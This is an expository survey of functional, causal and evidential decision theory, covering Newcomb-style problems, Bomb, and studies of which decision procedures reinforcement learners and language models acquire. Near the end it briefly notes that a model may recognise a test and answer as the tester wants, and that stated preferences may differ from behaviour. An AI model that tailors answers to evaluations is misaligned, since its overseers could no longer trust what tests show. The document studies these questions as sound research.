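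The agent could instead intervene on its inner workings, the brain or circuitry that turns what it perceives into what it does. These cause the act and, because the predictor scanned the agent, also the forecast. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, setting the inner workings to a one-boxing type gives an expected $990,000, and setting them to a two-boxing type gives $11,000. The agent therefore takes one box. This works only if the intervention changes the inner workings from time 0, before the scan. If it changed them after the scan, the forecast would stay the same and two-boxing would yield $1,000 more.

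Finally, the agent could cut at the output of the abstract computation it carries out. In this graph, arrows lead from the output to the agent's act, to the beliefs of anyone who predicts the agent accurately, and to the choices of other agents that carry out the same computation. Taking one box is again worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

The last two cuts lead to different choices in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that run the same algorithm but have no causal connection. Changing one agent's circuitry doesn't affect the other's, but changing the output of their shared computation changes both choices.

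| Where the agent cuts | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconnected agent with the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its act | two-box | defect |
| Its inner workings | one-box | defect |
| The output of its computation | one-box | cooperate |

The method doesn't specify where to cut the graph. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, a correspondent suggests that FDT isn't a rival decision theory. On this view, people who two-box have a sound theory but have drawn the wrong graph, because they don't know how to represent an excellent predictor. A causal decision theorist would reply that her graph is accurate, since it shows that the agent's procedure influenced the forecast and that the act at time 2 didn't.

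Sjölander adds a node for the decision theory an agent follows, and imagines a policy-maker who can set that node for a whole population. Let D be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the policy-maker switches everyone from EDT to CDT. With the standard prizes, the population gets more money under CDT if D is below 0.001, and under EDT if D is above it. D could easily exceed 0.001 if the predictor detects how people reason, but it is zero if the predictor looks only at height. The policy-maker can use this result to decide what to teach at time 0, but it doesn't settle whether someone at time 2 should treat her own choice as if it were the policy-maker's.

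### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as variants of one formula:

- CDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
- FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for its graph and x for what it has observed. V is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value, and "do" marks the surgery. ACT is the node for the agent's physical act, and "OBS = x" means that the agent updates its beliefs on x. Inside the second "do", "FDT(P, G, x)" is the node for the output of the agent's own decision function. The agent can name this output before knowing what it is, just as someone can write "the sum of these receipts" before adding them up.

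FDT therefore differs from CDT both in where it intervenes in the graph and in how it uses observations. A CDT agent that sees a full box rules out the possibility that the box is empty. An FDT agent uses the observation only to choose which node to intervene on, here the output of FDT on seeing a full box.

An FDT agent that sees two full boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem therefore still compares the average payoffs of the two policies, which are $990,010 if it sets the node to "one box" and $11,000 if it sets the node to "two boxes". The second average gives 99 percent weight to the case where the large box is empty, even though the agent can see that it is full.

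Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems "subjunctively depend" on a function if both compute it. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies whatever a calculator shows, her notes depend on the calculator both causally and subjunctively. But if that calculator and another both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other.

The formula takes the graph as given. Pearl and others have shown how to discover causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for the arrows that lead from mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

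### Agents that don't run FDT

As written, the formula doesn't help an agent choose unless the agent runs FDT. Suppose a CDT agent draws an accurate graph of its own situation. Its act and the predictor's forecast both depend on what CDT outputs, so changing FDT's output changes neither, and the formula assigns both acts the same value. The formula doesn't help nearly all people either, since they follow no decision theory exactly.

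The obvious repair is to replace FDT's output with the output of whatever algorithm the agent runs. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, states FDT in this way. For each option a, the agent calculates

Σ P(s ‖ δ ranks a highest) × V(a, s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, V(a, s) is the value of doing a in that state, and δ is the algorithm the agent uses to rank its options. The double bar means "on the supposition that". A CDT agent should then one-box, because if its algorithm had ranked one-boxing highest, the predictor would probably have filled the box.

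The agent can't follow this advice while it still runs CDT. If it abandons CDT at time 2 and takes one box, a predictor that modelled only its CDT reasoning will have left that box empty, and the agent gets nothing. A defender can answer that the agent's algorithm includes whatever made it change its mind, and that a good enough predictor would have modelled that too. But then "the agent's algorithm" means everything about the agent that affects its choice, not just its decision theory.

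Schwarz gives an example in which the supposition changes facts from before the agent existed. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. But he already knows he exists, just as the agent in the transparent problem already knows the box is full. Anyone who rejects FDT's advice in that problem will probably reject it here too.

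### Supposing the impossible

A mathematical function can't give a different output for the same input, so an FDT agent that imagines its function doing so is imagining something impossible. Schwarz asks why the agent can't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Agents of that kind could exist, so the supposition isn't a mathematical falsehood.

Kocurek thinks this ordinary supposition is usually enough. His point depends on an ambiguity. There are eight planets, and the number of planets could have been nine, but the number eight could not have been nine. In the same way, "my algorithm could have recommended one-boxing" is possible if it means that the agent could have had a different algorithm, and impossible if it means that this function could have had a different output. The possible reading already leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking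 in the smoking lesion problem. On Kocurek's account, an agent needs the impossible reading only if it is certain which function it runs and would stay certain whatever the function recommended. People rarely have that certainty, although an artificial agent with access to its own source code might.

The possible reading has a drawback that may explain why Yudkowsky and Soares don't adopt it. Suppose two agents on opposite sides of the universe run the same function by coincidence. If one had been a different kind of agent, the other would still have been just as it is. Their choices change together only if the function itself has a different output. The possible reading therefore gives neither agent a reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where FDT is supposed to recommend cooperation.

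Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant in which the agent imagines making its decision with another function. They reject it because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Their objection is correct if the agent imagines switching functions at time 2. If it imagines having had the other function since time 0, the predictor would have modelled that one instead, and the agent doesn't have to imagine anything impossible.

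Schwarz has three worries about the impossible reading:

- Mathematicians accept whatever follows from a supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty, but it would also have contained a million dollars and a round square.
- The agent must stay certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Its degrees of belief then break the laws of probability, and FDT needs probabilities to calculate expected values.
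- If FDT had given a different output in one problem, it might have given different outputs in others as well. Unless the agent can hold those fixed, it might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. This shows that people can reason while they are uncertain about mathematics, but it is less clear that it helps an agent that already knows its function's output and has to suppose a different one.

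Kocurek answers the second worry by arguing that someone who supposes an impossibility is trying out different meanings for her words. She can reason with an unusual sense of "not" while we describe her beliefs using the ordinary one, and her probabilities, as we describe them, remain coherent. However, she still has to choose which new meanings are reasonable, and Kocurek accepts that the problem remains for that choice.

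Demski calls the lack of an account "a grave difficulty" in his comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, but he doubts that CDT escapes it, because if the physical world is fully mathematical, imagining a different act also means imagining different mathematics. Schwarz denies that CDT requires this. When a two-boxer considers what would happen if she took one box, she can imagine that her reasoning favoured one box while the contents stayed the same, which is possible because predictors sometimes make mistakes.

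### Two identical programs

Even if FDT's suppositions are obscure, the best reason to count more than what an act causes is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of a deterministic program. Someone copies the program, moves the copy so far away that no signal could pass between the two before they choose, and gives both the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself, and each wants money only for itself.

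CDT recommends taking the $1,000, since nothing the program does affects the other program's choice. If the program assigns a 1 percent probability to the other sending the million, CDT gives taking the $1,000 an expected value of $11,000 and sending the million an expected value of $10,000. But unless a computer malfunctions, the two programs will do the same thing, so a program that sends the million will receive a million rather than the expected $10,000.

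Suppose each program also has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes, the other writes too, and neither could make the boards differ even if offered $10 million to do so. In this sense, a program can decide what will appear on a board light-years away by writing on its own board.

Two of the usual replies to one-boxers don't apply to this case. Nobody is rewarding an irrational disposition, and the program doesn't need to have committed itself earlier, because the argument for sending the million is just as good after the copying as before.

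A causal decision theorist can still answer that one program doesn't control the other just because their outputs match. Whatever the other program does, this one ends up with $1,000 more by taking the money. Her opponents say she is comparing outcomes that can't happen, such as sending the million and receiving nothing. She can reply that any act a deterministic program won't perform is impossible in the same sense, so every theory has to consider some impossible outcomes. Her position is consistent, but she has to accept that two programs following her advice will certainly get $1,000 each when they could have had $1,000,000 each.

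EDT also recommends sending the million, so the case doesn't support FDT over EDT. It may even favour EDT if the copies are imperfect. If one program has a slightly different memory, an EDT agent needs only the probability that the two programs' choices will match, and should send the million if that probability is above 0.5005. An FDT agent needs to know whether the other program's slightly different function would have had a different output if the agent's own function had. The definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't settle this, because it covers only systems that compute the same function.

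### Bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample to FDT is called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing in Left if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, with a happy life ahead of you, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

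CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking Left, because if your algorithm had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same and there would be no bomb.

FDT violates a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent that is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act with the highest payoff. Some object that nobody should ever be completely certain of a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

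For someone who doesn't yet know the prediction, a policy of taking Left carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

Demski replies that FDT does what is best by the probabilities that define the problem. He compares someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and now calls the bet irrational. But the gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have fallen, while the person looking at the bomb can still avoid it for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who can still walk away without paying, and many people would expect a gambler who cares only about himself to do that.

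Another commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, the prediction concerns what you would do without one, so you can safely adopt the policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. UDT then recommends taking Right when you see the bomb, as common sense does.

If the simulation does see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking Left keeps the bomb out of the real box, which is a reason to take it if you care about both versions, but not if you care only about yourself. The commenter thinks people may well be selfish in this way. UDT can't accommodate such values, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me".

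Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity. In his version, the predictor forecasts what you would do if you saw a bomb in Left, and may do so without simulating you. FDT still recommends Left, but you can no longer justify taking it by saying that you might be a simulation.

One might also distrust intuitions about odds of one in a trillion trillion. A real person who found such a note should sooner suspect that someone had misled her about the predictor. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog avoids this problem in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (June 2026) by using a predictor that is 99.9 percent accurate. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and the predictor wakes only those who it predicts will cut off a leg thirty years later, painfully and for no further benefit. Under FDT, people who have been awake for thirty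 years should cut off a leg.

Demski's gambler doesn't help defenders of FDT here, because people who follow its advice will regularly lose a leg. But defenders can compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker, with the leg in place of the $1,000. People who would refuse to give up the leg almost never wake up, and many who would pay the driver think facts like this matter.

### Predictors that never run the algorithm

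FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. MacAskill imagines one that knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another might go by the agent's past choices, or paint the visible box green because green is the agent's favourite colour. None of these predictors runs the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so FDT seems to treat their accuracy as mere correlation and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in the vast majority of Newcomb problems, although one-boxing was supposed to be its great attraction.

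Demski accepts part of this. He sees no reason to one-box against every weak predictor, and suggests that some problems are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. A Scot who takes both boxes from a predictor that fills the box for every Scot gets $1,001,000, so two-boxing is hardly an embarrassment there. (As with Neal's predictor, the Scot must not know the rule, or EDT would recommend two-boxing as well.)

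Demski also thinks the link between nationality and choice could be more than a correlation. Suppose that 10 percent of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that shaped how they choose, and that you are one of them. If your reasoning had come out differently, theirs might have too, though they may be too few to change what the predictor believes about Scots.

MacAskill replies to the first point that people who favour one-boxing don't usually ask how the predictor works. The simple expected-value argument for one-boxing does indeed depend only on the predictor's accuracy. But an FDT supporter can say that this argument is wrong, since it would also lead people to give up smoking in the lesion case.

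MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. If a brain lesion causes people to one-box and also causes money to appear in the box, FDT recommends two-boxing. The lesion might instead lead to the money only because someone looks at the lesion, works out what the person will do and fills the box. If this observer counts as a predictor, FDT recommends one-boxing. We could make the observer gradually simpler until it understands nothing, and at some point a tiny change would reverse the advice.

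Demski answers that under every theory based on expected value, a tiny change can alter the advice by making one option slightly better than another. But in those cases, the two options are almost equally good when the advice changes. In MacAskill's example, by contrast, the advantage of one-boxing would jump from minus $1,000 to $979,000. FDT could avoid the jump if dependence came in degrees, or if the agent were unsure whether the observer counted as a predictor.

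### The exchange of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT fails even in the original problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. Suppose the predictor uses a different algorithm whose output reliably matches the agent's. To apply FDT, the agent must know what the predictor's algorithm would have output if the agent's own had, impossibly, given a different answer. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact about this, so the agent can't use FDT to choose.

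A natural repair, asking what the agent would expect if it learned that its algorithm one-boxes, turns FDT into a version of EDT. If a gene makes people two-box and the predictor checks for the gene, learning that one's algorithm one-boxes is evidence that one lacks the gene, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing. FDT is supposed to treat the gene like the smoking lesion and recommend two-boxing.

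Limiting the repair to correlations with other algorithms doesn't help either. We can add to the smoking case a simple algorithm that checks for the lesion and, if it finds one, damages the agent's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her choice is now correlated with the output of another algorithm, so under the theory she should not smoke.

In July 2026, a defender of FDT replied with a "pragmatic" version that avoids impossible suppositions. The agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. It then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision process, where two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other. For each likely match, it works out which choice would be best if the other process did the same, and weights the result by the probability that the match is real. If no match offers an improvement, it does what CDT recommends. This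 version also handles MacAskill's two calculators, since they match once we relabel the minus sign.

The agent looks for matches with ordinary methods, such as comparing code, testing both processes on many inputs to see where they differ, and running randomised trials of a predictor that claims to be accurate. A simulation of the agent would pass these tests, but a gene would not. The advice changes more than once as predictors become more sophisticated. The agent takes both boxes if the predictor relies on nationality, and usually does the same if the predictor is a perceptive person using instinct. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent takes one box. An agent that could detect that it was in a simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

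The weighting also removes the jump that worried MacAskill. If c is the probability that a 99 percent accurate predictor really matches the agent, the advantage of one-boxing is 980,000c − 1,000 dollars, which rises smoothly with c and becomes positive when c is just above 0.001. But this low threshold makes two-boxing harder to justify against the gene-based predictor. An agent that assigns even a 0.2 percent chance to the predictor secretly modeling its reasoning should take one box, unless it has a rule for ignoring matches it can't confirm.

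The pragmatic version gives FDT a usable method, but it only partly answers the June critique. Testing two processes on many inputs shows that their outputs agree, but the critique asked for more than agreement. Randomised trials can provide more. If experimenters assign people different ways of deciding and the forecasts change accordingly, the predictor is responding to how people decide. However, this shows that a procedure at time 0 influences the forecast, which causal decision theorists already accept.

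The July reply also argues that Bomb belongs to game theory, where one player's best move depends on what others expect. Suppose a hacker locks a company's data only if he expects it to pay $100, because a failed attack would cost him money. A policy of refusing to pay prevents almost every attack. Once in a trillion trillion times, the hacker wrongly expects the company to pay and it loses its data, but the policy is still worth having.

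However, game theorists usually require a strategy to be the best one from every point in the game onwards. A company that meets this requirement will pay once the hacker has locked its data. Demski describes UDT, in single-player games, as what we get by dropping the requirement. So treating Bomb as a game doesn't settle whether someone who can see the bomb should take Left.

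## Which decision procedures do trained AI systems end up with?

Companies train today's AI systems rather than programming the formula for CDT or FDT into them, though a designer could in principle do that. In reinforcement learning, a program tries acts, receives a number called a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the acts that earned high rewards. The designers write the rule for these adjustments and decide what earns reward, and they can do both without considering predictors. Large language models first learn to predict human text, which contains arguments for competing decision theories, and most then go through reinforcement learning. The procedure such a system uses in Newcomb's problem is a by-product of its training, so even its designers have to discover it by mathematics or experiment.

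### What the learner compares

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem many times and takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p, perhaps from reading the learner's code, but can't foresee how the learner's random choice will turn out in a particular round. It fills the opaque box with probability p. The average payoffs are then:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

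If a learner one-boxes with probability p = 0.9 and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, one-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000. A learner that compares these averages will take both boxes more often, which lowers p, so the predictor fills the box less often. Both averages fall, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead at every value of p. The learner drifts until it nearly always takes both boxes and earns little more than $1,000 a round. Yet a policy of one-boxing with probability p averages 999,000p + 1,000 dollars, which is highest at p = 1. The learner doesn't find this better policy because it only compares the two acts under its current one.

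The result is different if the predictor foresees the particular act. If it is usually right, the learner gets far more on average in rounds where it takes one box, so it drifts towards one-boxing. With the same code, the learner ends up choosing as CDT recommends against one predictor and as EDT recommends against the other.

*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) tested basic reinforcement learners on Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The learners came to choose the act with the highest expected utility in both, and the paper suggests that designers who don't want this would need to add methods from CDT. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a general reason for such results. An agent that repeats whatever has been followed by high rewards in similar problems behaves as EDT recommends,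 because EDT ranks acts by the results associated with them, which is what a record of past rewards measures.

However, "what has worked well" depends on which rounds the learner counts. Suppose the predictor knows only p, and the learner has played 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 and 1,000 at p = 0.1. Over all 2,000 rounds, one-boxing has averaged $820,000 and two-boxing $181,000, because most of the one-boxing happened while the box was usually full. Within each set of 1,000 rounds, two-boxing averaged $1,000 more. A learner that pools its whole history will favour one-boxing for now, while one that looks only at recent rounds will favour two-boxing.

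### Ratifiable policies

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) worked out which policies learners can end up with when their surroundings respond to their policy. In their everyday example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know which days those are, and the data will show that careful driving prevents accidents without slowing journeys much. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it, which slows its journeys and cancels some of the safety benefit.

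A policy is "ratifiable" if every act the agent ever takes under it has the highest expected reward available to an agent with that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable when the predictor reads the policy. The opaque box would always be full, so taking both boxes would earn $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because the opaque box would always be empty and taking it alone would earn nothing. It is the only ratifiable policy in this version of the problem.

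Bell and colleagues' main theorem concerns "value-based" learners, which estimate each act's expected reward and choose by those estimates. It assumes that the learner becomes almost certain to choose an act whose estimate is highest or nearly so, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner settles on is ratifiable in the situations it keeps meeting. If some other act were better under that policy, its estimates would eventually reflect that and the learner would change its policy.

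The second assumption normally requires the learner to keep trying every act occasionally. A learner that stops experimenting may keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would pay $1,000 more. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only the weaker condition that all the acts a learner continues to take must earn the same. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition.

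The theorem doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has predicted your policy and gone to the city where he expects to find you. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks better can't do this, so its policy never settles.

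Bell and colleagues ran their experiments on two problems other than Newcomb's. The first was a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad as meeting him in Damascus. The best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and it is also the only ratifiable one. The learners began by choosing almost at random and gradually became more decisive. Bell and colleagues varied how quickly this happened, with at least 20,000 simulated runs at each speed. The learners reliably found the best policy if they became decisive slowly enough.

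The second problem was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. One type of learner kept switching between moves, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that it never settles. Settling would not improve its score, because the only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which averages −3 a round, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock would draw every round and score 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would then win every time.

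These are small artificial problems, and Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to respond only partly to an agent's policy. The theorem also does not cover learners that adjust their policy directly, without estimating the value of each act. Many language models are trained this way.

### How the reward depends on what the overseer sees

So far the learner has received the money itself as its reward. In practice a person or another program often assigns the reward, and may not see the outcome. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it. The agent uses one decision theory to pursue a high score, and the overseer may use another to judge how good the agent's act was.

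Suppose the predictor is 90 percent accurate. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made, the score depends on the money and not on the overseer's decision theory. A CDT agent then takes both boxes, and an EDT agent takes only one. But suppose the overseer sees only the agent's choice and has to estimate its value. An EDT overseer gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000, while a CDT overseer always scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing. The agent's choice now causes its score, so CDT and EDT agents both choose whichever option the overseer scores higher.

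| Agent | Overseer | Choice if the overseer sees the money | Choice if the overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | two-box | two-box |
| CDT | EDT | two-box | one-box |
| EDT | CDT | one-box | two-box |
| EDT | EDT | one-box | one-box |

Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who believes in CDT agrees that it has probably won a million, so her honest estimate of its winnings is 900,000. But if she rewards the agent by such estimates, it will learn to one-box, which she thinks is a mistake. To make it two-box, she has to give scores that she knows are poor estimates of what it won.

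Oesterheld's proof assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either CDT or EDT. It therefore shows which theory prevails when an agent and its overseer follow different ones, but not which theory an agent would learn to follow. It also covers only single decisions and the two extreme cases, whereas many overseers see both the act and some of its results.

### An agent that compares policies

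A designer can avoid the drift to two-boxing by making the agent compare whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents that can't assign sensible probabilities to some possibilities. The agent calculates each policy's expected reward in the worst case it considers possible, then picks the policy with the highest result.

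In one version of Newcomb's problem, the visible box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, p, and has accuracy a, so it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). Raising p makes the opaque box more likely to be full but makes the agent less likely to take the visible $1. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss when a is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, which maximises its average reward.

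Aryal and colleagues conclude that the agent chose correctly and for the correct reason. But they gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule also seems to have made no difference, since the agent knew the whole set-up. An ordinary program that compared policies by expected reward would have made the same choices. The experiment shows that a designer can build in one-boxing by choosing what the agent compares, but not that training would produce such an agent.

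The worst-case rule did matter in another of their experiments, where the agent had to learn. One of two levers gave a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent, but in "risky" worlds the better lever could also bring a penalty of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, an ordinary agent that had assumed only 1 percent were risky had a catastrophe rate of 65 percent, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. An ordinary agent with the right assumption did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it 39.6 points short of the best possible policy, compared with only 0.4 for the ordinary agent.

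### What language models say they prefer

Researchers can ask language models which decision theory they favour. In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. Its capability questions test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, while its attitude questions measure which choice the model itself would make or endorse. A model can therefore score well on applying CDT while preferring EDT.

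The models in that first study are out of date, so its findings are mainly of historical interest. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reported that the models that one-boxed more often tended to be better at decision theory and more capable overall. Later evaluations found something similar. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to EDT, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues note in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Better reasoning might explain the trend, but so might training on more text by people who favour one-boxing.

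The attitude questions are also imperfect measures. In one, an assistant notices that Alice's program will produce an agent that acts more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn her. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* reports that Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This answer counts as favouring CDT, but it may just reflect a view about when assistants should speak up. Questions that set EDT against CDT also often can't distinguish EDT from FDT.

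*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* also describes an informal test from early 2026. All seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, said they would take one box. The six that also answered the smoking lesion problem all chose to smoke. Together, those answers match FDT. They could also come from a model that has read about both problems and repeats the more popular answer to each.

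When the same test reduced the million to $1,001, only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, one-boxing is then worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010, so EDT recommends two-boxing. FDT does too, even if the predictor models the agent's reasoning. One-boxing is better only if the accuracy is above about 99.95 percent. The post suggests that the models that kept to one box were more principled, but Grok worked out roughly the right figures and still chose one box, which no theory in the debate recommends at 99 percent accuracy. Its answer looks more like repetition of a familiar conclusion than an application of EDT or FDT. The test covered only a handful of conversations, however, and the post warns that small changes in wording altered the models' confidence.

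### Changing a model's theory by training it

The drift in the worked example can happen to a language model and also affect its answers to questions about philosophy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. The experimenters told the model that it was playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against another instance of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector gained 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

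For each prompt, the experimenters sampled 16 answers, scored each one by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight of the 16 cooperate. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages about 1.07. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though the answers would average 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

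After 70 rounds of training on 32 prompts, the model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. The training did not include these abstract questions. The experimenters warn that they designed the training to make the effect easy to produce and don't know how large it would be in ordinary commercial training.

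The new preference depended on how the question was worded. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating in a twin Prisoner's Dilemma is irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. But when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where FDT is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its written reasoning, it tended to reach the forum's view that cooperation is rational. A model that had simply accepted CDT should have answered both questions the same way.

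A commenter on the post shows that the drift doesn't require a value-based learner. Methods that adjust the policy directly also compare answers from the same version of the model, so every answer faces the same p and two-boxing always scores better. One could instead make many slightly different versions of the model and keep those that earn the most. The versions would differ in p, and those that one-boxed more often would find more full boxes. This selection can favour one-boxing for the same reason that pooling the 2,000 rounds did.

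The same post reports that two other models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT as their preferred theory in 100 out of 100 attempts. This needs explaining if reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT. A commenter who helped develop DTBench suspects that AI companies don't yet do much of the relevant training. Alternatively, the models' behaviour may have moved towards CDT while their stated opinions haven't, which a questionnaire about opinions wouldn't detect.

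### Cooperating with similar models

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported how nine language models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them, from 0 to 100 percent. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The researchers sampled ten choices from each model at each similarity level.

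Six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in seven of ten attempts, but never at 100 percent. GPT-4o, the oldest model, seemed to choose partly at random throughout.

The six models seem to follow EDT, and their written reasoning is consistent with this. They mostly pursued their own payoff, and as similarity rose they more often argued that the other player would reason as they did. The similarity at which EDT recommends switching to cooperation depends on what a figure like "70 percent similar" means. If it means that the other player copies the model's choice 70 percent of the time and otherwise defects, EDT recommends cooperating once similarity exceeds 50 percent. If the other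 player otherwise does the opposite of what the model does, the threshold is 75 percent. Kundu and colleagues found models making each assumption, though the first was more common.

The next experiment makes the EDT explanation less convincing. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models where the similarity score came from. The possible sources included the DTBench questions, which are relevant to how a player will choose, and random coin tosses assigned to each player, which are irrelevant. Gemini and Claude responded to scores from random sources much as they did to the others. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored the random scores, but even they sometimes cooperated when the random score was 100 percent. An EDT agent that understood the source would defect, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of matching choices. These models may have been reacting to the word "similarity" regardless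 of what the score measured.

Kundu and colleagues also used DTBench to calculate real similarity scores, by giving pairs of models 150 of its questions and counting how often they agreed. When the models played each other knowing these scores, they averaged 1.43 points, compared with 1.73 when the scores came from questions about moral choices. They therefore cooperated less when given the DTBench scores, even though DTBench is more relevant to the game. These scores show how alike two models are, but not which decision theory either follows.

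### Testing whether a model follows the theory it endorses

A model might recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the tester wants. One of the Kimi prompts disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma as two market stalls deciding whether to cut their prices. Before training, the model immediately identified the dilemma, remarked that puzzles of this kind are often designed to elicit cooperation with a copy, and then cooperated. Its choice fits EDT and FDT, but its guess about the puzzle's purpose may have influenced it.

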